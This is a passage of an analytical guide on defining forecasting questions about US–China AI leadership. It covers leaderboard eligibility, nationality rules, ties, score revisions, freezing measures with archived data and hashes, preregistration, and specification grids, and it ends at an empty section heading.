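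The public model must also be the one the tester scored. In 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to Arena that differed from the one it released. Arena said Meta should have made clear that this model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the released version and changed its policies. If Arena tested a model anonymously before launch, it now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Question writers should specify whether preliminary scores count.

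Restricting a question to open-weight models excludes most of America's best models but barely lowers China's top score. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, the top American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scores 159.4, about 8 points more than the top Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, at 151.6. Kimi K2.6 is open-weight, so it stays eligible under the narrower rule, and it leads OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, at 140.8, by about 11 points.

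A rule about reasoning effort would affect some measures and not others. Arena lists different settings as separate entries, such as Claude Opus 5 at high and at maximum effort, while Epoch AI gives a model one score for all its settings. Separate entries also make a rank hard to interpret. Kimi K3 was tenth in MUFG's table, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each appeared twice, with and without extended thinking. Counting each model once moves Kimi K3 up to eighth. If each developer gets only its best entry, Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, is fourth, behind Anthropic, Meta and Google and ahead of OpenAI.

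A price cap could change the result further. Axios reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena's text ranking while costing 40% less, so a cap at Kimi K3's price would exclude Opus 4.8. A question with a cap measures value for money, and its title should say so. The criteria also need to define price, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many tokens.

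Some eligible models will have no score on the snapshot date. Fable 5 was on Arena's text leaderboard the day after its release, but Opus 4.8 took nine days to appear. Arena added DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to its web development ranking on 10 September but not to its text ranking until 25 September. Google's Gemini 4 Argon joined the text ranking on 30 September, the last day of the third quarter. The changelog doesn't include times, and an addition after 5 p.m. in California would have missed a snapshot taken at 23:59 UTC.

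The simplest solution is to count only models that have a score when the snapshot is taken. A writer who wants to include late releases can allow a grace period, counting any model that was public on the last day of the quarter and has a score within, say, 30 days. The writer must then specify what happens if other models' scores change during those 30 days.

A changelog cannot reliably replace a stored copy of the ranking. Arena's changelog lists GPT-5.6 Sol as added to the text leaderboard on 31 July, but MUFG's table shows it in eleventh place on 23 July. The changelog also records Kimi K3's addition to the Agent Arena but not to the text or web development rankings, where the model had already appeared by then.

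### Whose model is it?

Most questions assign a model to the country where its developer has its headquarters. This is easy to check, and it matches Epoch AI's "country (of organization)" field. Joint or multinational developers are harder to assign to one country. For example, Epoch AI's December 2025 data list Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom, but its 2026 data list only the United States.

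Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked first in the December data, is listed under more than one country. If a model counts for every country listed, Britain shares the world lead. If only models with a single country count, GPT-5.2 moves into first place with 152.0, and the American lead over China falls from 8.7 points to 6.8. Using the parent company's headquarters avoids both results, since Google is American. The rules should also cover models with no country listed, such as Qwen 3.6 Flash in the 2026 data, although other entries make it obvious that Qwen models come from Alibaba.

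Someone interested in chips or export controls may care more about where a model was trained. A Chinese company that rents servers abroad, for example, may train its model outside China. But developers often don't say where they trained a model, and Epoch AI's data have no field for it, so a question that depends on this would often have to resolve as Ambiguous.

When a model's weights are open, companies other than its developer can sell it. Epoch AI tested Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks, an American hosting company, and still credited it to Moonshot AI and China. That is clearly right when the host doesn't change the model. Nationality is harder to assign if an American company downloads Kimi K3, trains it further on its own data and sells the result under a new name. The product is American if judged by the seller's headquarters, but most of the computing power and research behind it came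 from a Chinese developer.

The country of the base model's developer is the better choice if the question is which country can build frontier models, and the seller's country is better if the question is who earns money from AI. Either way, the criteria need a fallback for companies that don't disclose their base model, such as the country the data source lists on the snapshot date.

### Ties within the margin of error

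MUFG notes that the differences between first and tenth place on Arena often become statistically insignificant. Under a rule that uses only scores, there is always a leader unless the top scores are equal, but in a close quarter the lead may be due to chance.

One stricter rule requires the two models' confidence intervals not to overlap. It asks for more than the usual statistical test does. If the margins of error are *m* and *n*, and the errors are independent, a gap is significant when it exceeds

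√(m² + n²)

whereas separate intervals require a gap larger than *m* + *n*. With margins of 5 points each, the first threshold is about 7 points and the second is 10. Arena margins in a table from early 2025 saved on Hugging Face range from 3 to 7 points, so the five-point gap between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 that February was probably a tie under either test.

Arena's own ranks have also allowed ties. In the June 2025 table, four models with scores from 1,417 to 1,425 share third place. With the adjustment for style, they rank second, fourth, sixth and eighth. A question about rank therefore has to specify the rank column as well as the leaderboard.

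Requiring that intervals not overlap is too strict a rule for Epoch AI's index. GPT-5's interval is 146.4 to 157.6 and GPT-5.5's is 155.4 to 165.8, so the rule would call them tied, although their scores are 8 points apart. The models seem to share much of their error, since the upper limits for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 are all between 7.6 and 7.7 points above their scores. An error that raises every score equally doesn't change which model is ahead, so the intervals exaggerate the uncertainty about the order.

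A fixed minimum margin, such as 1 point on Epoch's index or 10 on Arena, is usually more practical. Anyone can check it, and it still works if the source stops publishing intervals. It doesn't guarantee that a lead is real, and the writer has to choose the number before seeing the scores.

The criteria must also specify how to count a tied snapshot. It can count for neither country, for both, or for whichever led the previous snapshot. Suppose the question is whether China will lead in two consecutive snapshots, and China leads in March, ties in June and leads again in September. The answer so far is No if ties count for neither country, and Yes under either of the other two rules.

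## Freezing the measure so that the question can be resolved later

The publisher of a measure can change it while a forecasting question is open, and most of the common measures of AI capability have already changed. If the criteria name only "Arena" or "the Artificial Analysis index", the administrator may have to resolve the question using a version quite different from the one forecasters had in mind.

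- Epoch AI refits its index as new results arrive, which changes the scores of old models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points between the end of 2025 and September 2026.
- Artificial Analysis changed the tests or weights in its Intelligence Index several times in 2026. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, enlarged its task set in January 2026 and recalculated the results of models it had already tested.
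- Arena introduced its adjustment for style in August 2024 as an option and made the adjusted ranking the default view the following year.
- OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had worn out. Models had met some of the problems in training, and many of the test cases that OpenAI checked failed correct answers.
- Hugging Face retired its Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular ranking of open-weight models, in March 2025.

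### One index, many versions

The Artificial Analysis index changed more often in 2026 than a quarterly question could ignore.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Three older tests replaced, including MMLU-Pro | The Decoder |
| 4.1 | 16 June 2026 | Three tests upgraded, one removed, more weight on agent tasks | Artificial Analysis |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August 2026 | New AI models to grade the answers | Artificial Analysis |
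| 4.2 | 4 September 2026 | Two tests added, GPQA Diamond removed, more weight on private tests | Artificial Analysis |
| 4.3 | Autumn 2026 | Terminal-Bench moved from 2.1 to 4.0, a banking test replaced | Artificial Analysis |
| 5.0 | Autumn 2026 | Nine tests in four categories of equal weight | Raschka |

The last row comes from a guide to the Artificial Analysis index by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. A question with quarterly snapshots in 2026 would have used version 4.0 in March, 4.1 in June and 4.2 or 4.3 in September. By December the index had reached version 5.0.1.

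Scores from different versions are not comparable. VentureBeat reported that the best models scored 73 on the version before 4.0 and 50 or below on 4.0. If someone had asked in 2025 whether a Chinese model would reach 60 by March, the change of version would have put that score out of reach for models from every country.

Smaller changes can mislead more easily because the numbers still look familiar. A copy of the version 4.0 ranking from 31 May, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), lists China's Qwen3.7 Max at 57 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 61. Version 4.1 was in use by the time Kimi K3 came out in July and also scored 57, so the equal scores don't mean that China made no progress in those six weeks. Qwen3.7 Max was four points behind Opus 4.8 on the old version, while Kimi K3 was slightly ahead of it on the new one.

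Artificial Analysis had good reasons for these changes. GPQA Diamond no longer separated the best models, and private tests are harder to game. If a question writer doesn't adopt a publisher's changes, the question will still have the old version's faults.

### Why old scores move on Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI warns that "values may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed". This happens because its item response model estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. For a single benchmark, rearranging the formula gives

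C = D + (1/α) log(s/(1 − s))

where *C* is the model's ability, *s* its score, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* the slope. The score is fixed once the test is over. The difficulty and slope are estimates that depend on every model that has taken the benchmark.

Suppose the slope is 0.2. An American model scores 70% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, so its ability is 154.2. A Chinese model scores 60% on another benchmark with a difficulty of 152, so its ability is 154.0. Then a dozen new models are tested on both benchmarks, and their results raise the second benchmark's estimated difficulty to 152.5. The Chinese model's ability rises to 154.5 and it takes the lead, although neither model has been tested again. Real scores rest on at least four benchmarks, so one new difficulty estimate usually moves them less.

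The scale can also stretch. Epoch AI converts abilities to index points with its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5:

index = 130 + 20(C − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

If new results bring the two anchors' abilities closer together, every other gap on the scale widens. This cannot change the order of the models, but it can push a gap past a threshold. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the anchors.

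New benchmarks and new test runs also change the index scores. According to Epoch AI's overview of the method, the index uses 41 benchmarks, and in July 2026 Bogaart and colleagues reported that it had gained seven more. For each benchmark, the index takes a model's best result across all settings, so a later run with more reasoning effort can raise that result but never lower it.

Two of Epoch AI's tables show how much scores have moved. The first, from a comparison of the United States and China, is undated, but its newest models came out in December 2025, so it probably dates from around the turn of the year. The second, from an analysis of reasoning models, uses data from 1 September 2026.

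| Model | Around the end of 2025 | 1 September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 146.76 | 147.06 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.03 | 144.63 | +0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.28 |
| Qwen3-Max | 145.28 | 143.82 | −1.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.60 | 146.47 | +1.87 |

Scores changed most for the newest models, probably because a new model has few results, so each later one counts for more. Among 19 models from the second half of 2025, the average change was 0.9 points in either direction, compared with 0.4 for 26 models from the first half. This complicates quarterly snapshots, because the models that determine their results are usually new.

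A one-point lead between two new models has roughly a 27% chance of reversing over the next eight months, compared with about 3% for a three-point lead and 0.1% for a five-point lead. This estimate assumes that revisions to different models are independent and normally distributed, with an average size of 0.9 points. Among many pairs of models, some larger swings will still occur. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 0.7 points behind Qwen3-Max to 2.7 points ahead.

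Here is the snapshot for 31 December 2025, calculated from each table. The gap in months uses Epoch AI's rule that scores within one point count as equal.

| | Table from around the end of 2025 | Table from 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World's best model | Gemini 3 Pro (153.99) | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.07) |
| Best Chinese model | Qwen3-Max (145.28) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.47) |
| American lead in points | 8.7 | 8.6 |
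| American lead in months | 8.5 | 6.7 |

Both countries' best models changed, but the lead in points hardly did. A question about which country led would resolve the same way on either table, but the answer to which company led would change from Google to OpenAI, partly because Epoch AI had begun to score GPT-5.2 Pro separately from GPT-5.2.

The answer to a question about whether China was more than eight months behind would also change from Yes to No. In the later table, the best Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, is within a point of o3, so o3 no longer counts as better. The next American record, o3-pro, is 1.04 points above DeepSeek-V3.2. If it had been only 1.00 points above, the gap would have been 4.8 months.

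The September table also includes Epoch AI's own score for Kimi K3, 157.33. That is almost two points above scaling01's July estimate but within his 90% interval. It is also just below Claude Opus 4.8's score of 157.73. Kimi K3 still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the nearest-model method gives the same gap in months as before.

### First-release and revised values

Economists have dealt with this problem for decades, because statistical offices publish a first estimate of a quarter's output soon after the quarter ends and revise it as slower sources arrive. In 2012 Britain's Office for National Statistics reported that output had fallen for two quarters in a row, which is the usual definition of a recession. In June 2013 it revised one of the falls to zero, so the period no longer counted as a recession. A question on whether Britain would enter a recession that winter would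 have resolved Yes on the first figures and No on the revised ones.

Economists store each vintage of a data series separately. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs a public database, ALFRED, where users can look up a series as it stood on a past date. Researchers can then test a forecasting method on the figures that forecasters had at the time.

A snapshot of AI models has two dates, the day by which a model must be available and the date of the data file. These are the same under a first-release rule, while a revised-value rule uses a later file, perhaps from the day the question resolves.

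Revised values draw on more test results and include models that nobody had tested by the end of the quarter, so they usually identify the best model more accurately. But waiting for them delays resolution, and forecasters have to predict how future refits will change the scores. Revised scores may also measure something slightly different. Statisticians who revise a growth figure mostly aim to measure the same thing better, whereas Epoch AI may have added new benchmarks, which can partly change what the score measures. The first release is therefore the better choice for most quarterly questions.

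Questions about change over time are an exception and should take both scores from the same vintage. The best Chinese score rose by 12.1 points between the end of 2025 and 1 September 2026 (from 145.28 to 157.33) when each score comes from its own date's vintage, but by 10.9 points within the September vintage. More than a point of the apparent progress is therefore due to revision.

### Three ways to freeze a measure

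| Method | What stays fixed | What can still change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the version and data | Tests, weights and settings | Only the models | Somebody may have to run old tests, and they can saturate |
| Freeze the procedure and rerun it | Code and rules | The data that go in | Somebody has to do the work |
| Accept what a named source shows on the date | The source and the date | Tests, weights and method | Forecasters have to predict the publisher's choices as well |

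Pinning the version gives a threshold its clearest meaning. But a publisher that has moved to a new version may not test new models on the old one, and then the question writer has to pay for the tests. The Decoder reports that running version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index cost between $988 and $2,322 for each of four leading models. At those prices, testing two models a quarter for a year would cost roughly $8,000 to $19,000. Outsiders can't run the old version at all if some of its test questions are private.

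A pinned test can also saturate while the question is open. DeepSeek V4 Pro already scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond in April 2026. Once a Chinese model reaches 95%, no American model can lead it by more than five points, so a question about whether the gap will fall below five points is nearly settled before it opens.

Some publishers freeze part of a measure themselves. One test in the Artificial Analysis index produces Elo ratings, which shift as new models join. Raschka notes that Artificial Analysis freezes the ratings used in the official total, while those on its website can still change. Someone who recalculates the total from the current ratings may get a slightly different answer, so the question's criteria should name the official total.

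Freezing the procedure suits comparisons over several years. Epoch AI publishes the code for its index, so a question writer can store a copy and run it on the results available in 2028. The output may differ from Epoch AI's official scores by then, so the writer has to specify in the criteria that the question resolves based on the rerun.

Accepting the named source takes almost no work, and the publisher handles saturation. This works well when the question is only about order, but badly when it involves a threshold, as the fall from 73 to 50 shows. For a one-year question about which country leads, it is usually best to accept the source's current method and store a copy of its data on each snapshot date.

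### A frozen measure in research

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, froze Epoch AI's index to measure how far the models in academic papers were behind the best model available at the time. They kept 18,574 papers that tested language models out of 112,303 search results, and could calculate a gap for 12,668 of them. The median gap was 10.45 points.

The study's plan was registered in advance, and all its scores come from an April 2026 copy of Epoch AI's data, which covers about 165 models. The copy and its digital fingerprint are on the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers store plans and data. The scores have since changed. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the most common pair in one of the analyses, are 12.63 points apart in the April data and 13.24 in the September table. Without the stored copy, someone repeating the study would get different results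 and might not know why.

Gringras and Salahshoor's analysis also shows how much can depend on a minor rule. They compared each model with a stronger one from the same family if the two came out within 90 days of each other. In their data, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 is one day earlier, which would put the models 91 days apart, exclude the pair, and cut the median gap from 12.63 points to 8.54.

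Missing test dates had an even larger effect. Most papers omit them, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay would have raised the main result from 10.45 points to 14.84, and assuming a year would have lowered it to 3.83. Registering the rule in advance stops anyone from choosing the delay that gives the result they want, though 180 days may still be wrong.

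A frozen plan is of little use if nobody stores the data it will need. One registered analysis was never run because it needed the price of each model on every test date since 2022, and the researchers had only notes on costs in April 2026.

Gringras and Salahshoor will repeat the study in the second quarter of 2028 with the same protocol. Their online tool follows Epoch AI's quarterly updates but keeps the registered thresholds, such as the 12 points that count as a large gap. Keeping the thresholds fixed is reasonable as long as a point stays roughly the same size. If Epoch AI changes its anchors, 12 points could represent a larger or smaller difference in capability than it does now.

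### The procedure, step by step

1. Name the source and the view. This means the web page or file, the table, the column and any filters. For Arena, "the text ranking with style adjustment, whether or not that is the default" would have survived the change of default view.

2. Archive the data and code. A link is not enough, because Epoch AI updates the public file of its model database every day. Epoch AI offers its benchmark data as a download, under a licence that lets anyone republish them with credit. If the method involves a rerun, the writer has to store the code as well, along with a note of its version.

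3. Record a hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. Anyone can later check the stored file against the published hash. The hash proves only that the file has not changed since the hash appeared, so the writer should post it somewhere public on the snapshot date. Data for future snapshots don't exist yet when the question opens, so at that point the writer can hash only the criteria and the code.

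4. Fix the rules for rounding and missing data. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point on Epoch AI's index. In the September table they have 162.48 and 161.71, which is a tie after rounding to whole numbers. On lmlearning.cn's copy of the Artificial Analysis ranking, three American entries and Qwen3.7 Max all have 57. Models without a score can simply be left out, as in *Frontier Lag*, with no estimates in their place.

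5. Rank the fallback sources. Other copies of the same data should come first. Switching to another measure is risky even when the two usually agree. Gringras and Salahshoor found a correlation of 0.93 between Epoch AI's index and Arena ratings across 53 models. But when they repeated the comparison of models from the same family on the Artificial Analysis index, the median gap was zero. A high correlation across strong and weak models says little about which of the two best models is ahead.

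6. Say who decides, and when the question is annulled. The person who decides should have no forecast on the question. Annulment should depend on a fact that anyone can check, such as a missing file, and only if that fact could change the answer. If China has already won enough snapshots, the loss of the last one doesn't matter.

### A complete frozen question

This hypothetical question is about the size of the lead, which needs more protection from later changes to the measure than the countries' ranking does. Eight points is slightly less than the American lead at the end of 2025.

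> Will the American lead over China on the Epoch Capabilities Index be smaller than 8 points in at least two of the four quarterly snapshots of 2027?
>
> 1. The measure is the general score in the data file that Epoch AI offers for download with the index. Scores for single domains, such as mathematics, do not count.
> 2. The question writer downloads the file between 23:00 and 23:59 UTC on 31 March, 30 June, 30 September and 31 December 2027. Within 24 hours the writer uploads it to a public archive and posts its SHA-256 hash under the question.
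> 3. A model is eligible if it has a general score in that file and any member of the public can use it or download it at that time. Its country is where the parent company of the developer that released it has its headquarters.
> 4. A is the highest American score and C the highest Chinese score. G and S are the scores of GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same file. The American lead is 20(A − C)/(G − S), without rounding. A negative lead counts as smaller than 8, but a lead of exactly 8 does not.
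> 5. Nobody estimates scores for models that lack them. Later revisions have no effect.
> 6. If Epoch AI changes its benchmarks or statistical method, the new scores count, provided that they include GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it publishes an old and a new version side by side, the old one counts.
> 7. If the file is unavailable, the writer uses the first of these that exists: the current table on the index's web page; the latest public archive copy of the file from the previous seven days; the first file that Epoch AI publishes in the following seven days. If none exists, or the data lack a score needed in clause 4, the snapshot is missing. No other index can replace this one.
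> 8. An administrator with no forecast on the question publishes each calculation within a week. Anyone can object during the next week, and a second administrator then makes the final decision.
> 9. The question resolves Yes once two snapshots have met the condition, and No once that is impossible. If missing snapshots still leave the answer open after the last date, it resolves as Annulled.
> 10. Forecasting closes on 30 March 2027.

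In a trial run, the two tables give leads of 8.71 and 8.60 points for the end of 2025, so that snapshot would not have met the condition with either table. On 1 September 2026 the lead was 5.15 points (162.48 − 157.33), which would have met it.

The formula in clause 4 protects the threshold against a change of scale. If Epoch AI multiplied every score by ten, the numerator and denominator would both grow tenfold and the lead would stay the same. New benchmarks or refits can still change the lead, because they can move the two top scores by different amounts. A forecaster who expects a lead close to 8 points should allow for a shift of a point or more.

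## Testing whether a definition fixed in advance favours one side

Freezing a definition stops anyone from changing it after seeing the result, but the writer can still choose a slanted one at the start. For example, a question might resolve Yes if a Chinese model tops any one of five leaderboards. If China has a 20% chance on each leaderboard and the five are independent, the chance of a Yes is 67%, even if the definition is frozen with archived data and published hashes.

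### What preregistration prevents

Scientists have the same two problems, and many now deal with the first by preregistering their studies, which means posting the analysis plan to a public registry before seeing the results. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) explain why this helps in *The Preregistration Revolution*. Even a simple study leaves the analyst several reasonable options, such as which observations to exclude. An analyst who chooses after looking at the data may favour options that give an attractive result, often without noticing.

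These options can change the result a great deal. In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card (0.89 times) to almost triple the odds (2.93 times), and 20 teams found a statistically significant effect.

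In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) had at least five analysts reanalyse the data behind each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the new results closely matched the original effect size, but 74% supported the original conclusion and 2% supported the opposite one. Similarly, in comparisons of AI models, the leader changes less often than the size of the lead. The new effects were smaller on average (0.49 against 0.73 on a standard scale). The original researchers may have favoured large effects, the new analysts may have favoured small ones, or both.

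*Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, and that other researchers can replicate them more often. This may be partly because careful researchers are more likely to preregister.

A registered plan can still be biased. Nosek and colleagues describe a researcher who registers a plan to try a series of exclusion rules and stop at the first one that produces a significant result. Anyone who reads the plan can see this, but the result is still worthless as evidence. The question about five leaderboards has the same problem.

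*The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* separates registering a prediction from registering a plan for analysing the evidence. In forecasting, forecasters usually make the predictions, while a separate question writer sets the plan. Forecasters can therefore read the criteria and adjust their probabilities for any slant. Readers who see only the question's title and the forecast cannot make that adjustment.

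### What a forecast on a frozen question means

A forecast on a frozen question is the probability that the measure will give a Yes, which can differ from the probability that the country leads. Let π be the probability that the country truly leads, in whatever sense the reader cares about. Let *s* be the chance of a Yes if it does lead, and *f* the chance of a Yes if it doesn't. Then

P(Yes) = πs + (1 − π)f

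P(lead given Yes) = πs / P(Yes)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the country truly leads, and a question based on the measure resolves Yes 70% of the time when it does and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The overall chance of a Yes is 22% (0.14 + 0.08). The chance that the country truly leads is then 64% after a Yes (0.14/0.22) and about 8% after a No (0.06/0.78).

The right forecast is 22%, which is the 20% chance of a true lead, plus the 8% chance of a false Yes, minus the 6% chance of missing a true lead. It is close to 20% only because the two errors nearly cancel out. A definition favours a country when a false Yes for it is more likely than a missed lead.

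If a measure gives a Yes in 40% of the cases where the country doesn't lead, the right forecast of a Yes rises to 46%, but the chance that the country truly leads after a Yes is only 30%. A newspaper reporting that forecasters give the country a 46% chance of leading would overstate their actual estimate of 20% by more than a factor of two. A forecaster who entered 20% anyway would score 0.135 worse on average on the Brier score.

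Readers can also work backwards from a forecast *F* to the belief behind it:

π = (F − f)/(s − f)

On the original measure, a forecast of 40% implies a 50% chance of a true lead. Nobody can observe *s* and *f* directly, so it's best to try a range of values.

### How an early definition can tilt the outcome

Question writers usually know how each side has performed recently. Nosek and colleagues describe a political scientist who registers a study of religiosity and volunteering. She has never looked at those variables, but she has already seen in the same data that political ideology is associated with charitable giving, so she can guess what she will find. Writers of AI questions know even more, because the scores are public. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had topped a global ranking in agentic coding, and a writer who wanted China to win could have picked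 that ranking the same day.

Delaying the first snapshot helps more when leads are short. Suppose a country leads a typical ranking 20% of the time, and keeps a lead from one quarter to the next with 80% probability. Those figures imply that when it is behind, it has a 5% chance of leading in the next quarter. After four quarters, its chance of leading is 45% if it started ahead and 14% if it started behind. Delaying the first snapshot by a year would therefore remove much, but not all, of the advantage a writer could give the country by picking a ranking it already leads.

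Some measures suit one country's strengths even if neither is ahead at the time. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg Intelligence thinks American developers use their plentiful chips to push performance as far as possible, while Chinese developers favour efficiency. A measure that includes cost would therefore help China. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. A measure of political openness would help the United States, though the result would depend on the language of the test. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

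Developers choose favourable tests too. The State of AI Report notes that DeepSeek's R1 paper reported wins over OpenAI's o1 on three well-known benchmarks, none by more than a point, while o1 stayed ahead on others. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no set of benchmarks that all the leading developers report. Some Indian developers give no score on GPQA Diamond, and outsiders cannot tell whether they skipped the test or withheld the result. A definition based on published scores therefore partly reflects developers' choices about which tests to run and which results to publish.

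Because CAISI fixed the list of benchmarks before its evaluation, it couldn't drop the tests on which DeepSeek did well. But fixing the list early is no evidence either way about whether the list was balanced.

### Training for the test

A frozen test also gives developers time to train for it. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. The developers could not see exactly which abilities each benchmark rewarded, but they learned from the difference between their expected and actual scores. Once they found that working on benchmarks raised scores faster than working on customers' needs, scores and customer satisfaction diverged.

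Keeping the tests private narrowed this gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Even without seeing the questions, a developer who sees enough scores can work out what kind of ability a test rewards. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

Evidence from real models is mixed. *NitiBench+* (2026) cites a project that rebuilt a public arithmetic test with new questions, on which several families of models did up to 13% worse. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that many frontier systems showed little sign of this problem, and recommends checking each model separately instead of applying an average correction to all. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that developers seem to optimise for with benchmarks that they don't, using only tests from 2024 or later so that the difficulty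 was similar. They found no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or selective reporting, but they had only about ten benchmarks of each kind.

Training for the test favours one country only if its developers do more of it. Epoch AI's evidence on open-weight models suggests that Chinese developers may. A question writer can look for this by choosing a benchmark with matched public and private parts, such as *NitiBench+*, which also has a third part in reserve. For the 13 models tested so far, the public and private scores differ by at most 0.16 points, so a new model that scores much higher on the public part was probably trained on those questions.

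### When the idea of capability moves on

People's idea of a capable model can change while the frozen definition stays the same. scaling01 sees one or two breaks in the trend of AI progress over about five years: reasoning models in late 2024, and perhaps agents after Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A definition from early 2024 based on short answers to single questions would have missed much of what people later meant by a leading model.

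On questions about the size of the gap, an old test will often favour the trailing country, because saturation shrinks the measured gap even if the leader has moved far ahead on newer tasks. Replacing the test isn't neutral either because, as Fogelson and colleagues argue, choosing a metric requires a view about which improvements in AI matter.

### The specification grid

A writer can test how much the definition matters by trying every reasonable combination of choices on past data. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. Four measures, three date rules and two eligibility rules make 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 specifications. This invented grid shows whether country A or country B leads in one past quarter under each specification.

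| Measure | All models: last day | All models: average | All models: months led | Open-weight: last day | Open-weight: average | Open-weight: months led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | A | B | B | B | B | B |
| Weighted average | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Item response index | A | A | A | B | B | B |
| Private tests | A | A | A | A | A | B |

A leads under 11 specifications (46%) and B leads under 13 (54%). These percentages are not the probabilities that each country leads, because some specifications are more sensible than others and many share the same data.

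The next step is to find the choice that flips the most results. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, propose a method called DECIDE, which changes one choice at a time and holds the others fixed. If *b* is a combination of the other choices and *f*(*j*, *b*) is the result when the choice being tested takes option *j*, then

importance = summary over all *b* of [spread of f(1, b), f(2, b), ...]

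The analyst decides how to measure and summarise the spread in results across definitions. When the result can only be A or B, the analyst can count how often switching definitions changes the leader, or how often at least one definition gives a different leader from the rest.

| Choice | Switches that change the leader | Combinations where the options disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible models | 7 of 12 (58%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
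| Measure | 13 of 36 (36%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Date rule | 6 of 24 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Eligibility ranks first by number of switches, which show how often two fair-minded writers who differed on one choice would get different answers. The measure ranks first by number of disagreements, which show how much room a biased writer has, since only one option needs to give the answer they want. Such a writer has more opportunities with four measures to choose from than with two eligibility rules.

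With real models in spring 2026, restricting the question to open-weight models changed the leading country on both Arena and Epoch AI's index. Switching between the two measures never changed it.

*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) follows the rule that the alternatives in a grid should be equally valid measures of the same concept. By that rule, the invented grid should be split in two, because the best open-weight model and the best model of any kind are different things. The full grid was nearly tied, but each half has a fairly clear winner. A wins 9 of the 12 specifications for all models, and B wins 10 of the 12 for open-weight models.

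Running the 24 specifications on the past eight quarters would give 192 results. The writer should report each country's share for every quarter, because a pooled figure would hide a change of leader. The results also contain much less information than 192 independent results would, as the same models often lead for several quarters.

The method of counting can affect which side a bet seems to favour. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected resources to become scarce, bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted price of five metals would rise over ten years. The price fell and Simon won. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the bet for all 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of them. An earlier study they cite counted the ten separate decades of the twentieth century and found that Simon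 would have won five by large margins. Because the 98 periods overlap heavily, they are closer to ten or eleven independent observations, and neither count is strong evidence about the next decade.

### Choosing a definition by its past results

A writer who picks the specification from the grid that gave the right answer most often in the past brings back the bias that freezing was meant to remove, because they are again choosing a definition after seeing results. Somebody also has to decide what the right answers were, and that person's opinions will affect which definition is chosen.

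Chance alone can make a useless specification look good. If each of the 24 specifications is no better than a coin toss and all are independent, any given one has a 3.5% chance of getting at least seven of eight quarters right, but there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will. That figure would be lower if the specifications were related, but the best of the 24 would still look better than it is.

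Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, has the same problem with its public leaderboards. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes a sales-forecasting contest in which many top teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, because they assumed that June sales would rise as in earlier years. Kaggle protects its contests by scoring entries on data that the teams haven't seen.

Nosek and colleagues recommend that researchers do something similar by exploring one part of the data, registering a plan, and only then opening the rest. A question writer could explore the quarters up to the end of 2025 and test the chosen definition on the 2026 quarters. But the writer probably remembers who led in 2026, so the test wouldn't be fully blind. The writer would do better to choose the definition for stated reasons and then publish the whole grid, so that readers can see how the question would have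 resolved under the other definitions.

### Remedies and what they cost

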